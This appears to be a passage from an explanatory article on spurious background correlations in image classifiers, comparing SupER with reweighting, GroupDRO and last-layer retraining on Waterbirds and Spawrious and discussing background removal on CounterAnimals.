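Removing the background also helps diagnose problems in a dataset. On CounterAnimals, CLIP was 15 points less accurate on animals photographed in unusual surroundings than on those in typical ones. Removing the backgrounds left 8.5 points of that gap, even when the true label was used to select the region to keep. The animals in unusual surroundings are apparently harder to recognize for other reasons, so the original gap overstates how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

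### When no counterexamples remain

The methods that tie on Waterbirds all benefit from the few birds on the wrong background. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares several methods on the usual version, where about 95% of the birds match their background, and on a strictly diagonal version, where all of them do. The paper's own method, SupER, uses no group labels or counterexamples, but the user has to name the general category, "bird".

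Given the word "bird", CLIP produces a map of the relevant pixels. Because the word doesn't distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, CLIP's own association between waterbirds and water is less likely to affect the map. A variational autoencoder encodes the picture in two parts, each with its own classifier. A penalty pushes the first classifier to rely on the pixels that CLIP marks and the second to rely on the rest. Only the first classifier makes predictions at test time.

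| Method | Worst group, 95% matching | Worst group, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Reweighting | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| GroupDRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary training on birds without background | 85.6% | 83.0% |

The simple remedies are better than SupER when the data contain counterexamples. Without counterexamples, last-layer retraining is barely better than ordinary training, because balancing the only two combinations of label and spurious feature leaves the two perfectly correlated. The same happens in the hardest block design of Spawrious, the dataset of dogs and backgrounds from an earlier section, where GroupDRO reached 49.9%, last-layer retraining 54.1% and SupER 79.9%. Reweighting gave the same results as ordinary training in all three block designs, presumably because their groups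 were already equally common.

SupER's separation needs careful tuning. On another collection of dog pictures, increasing the pressure towards independent coordinates first raised worst-group accuracy and then lowered it. On Spawrious, replacing the word "dog" with "animal" lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average.

Liu and colleagues included the last row of the table as an upper limit on accuracy, and they suspect that methods above it have overfitted to the benchmark. Cropping could also have removed useful detail, so the evidence for overfitting is suggestive at best. Either way, small differences on Waterbirds mean little, because the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranges from 62% to 71% across these papers. On the strictly diagonal version, cutting out the bird was slightly more accurate than SupER and required no separation inside the network. Both approaches work because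 someone has specified that the task is about the bird.
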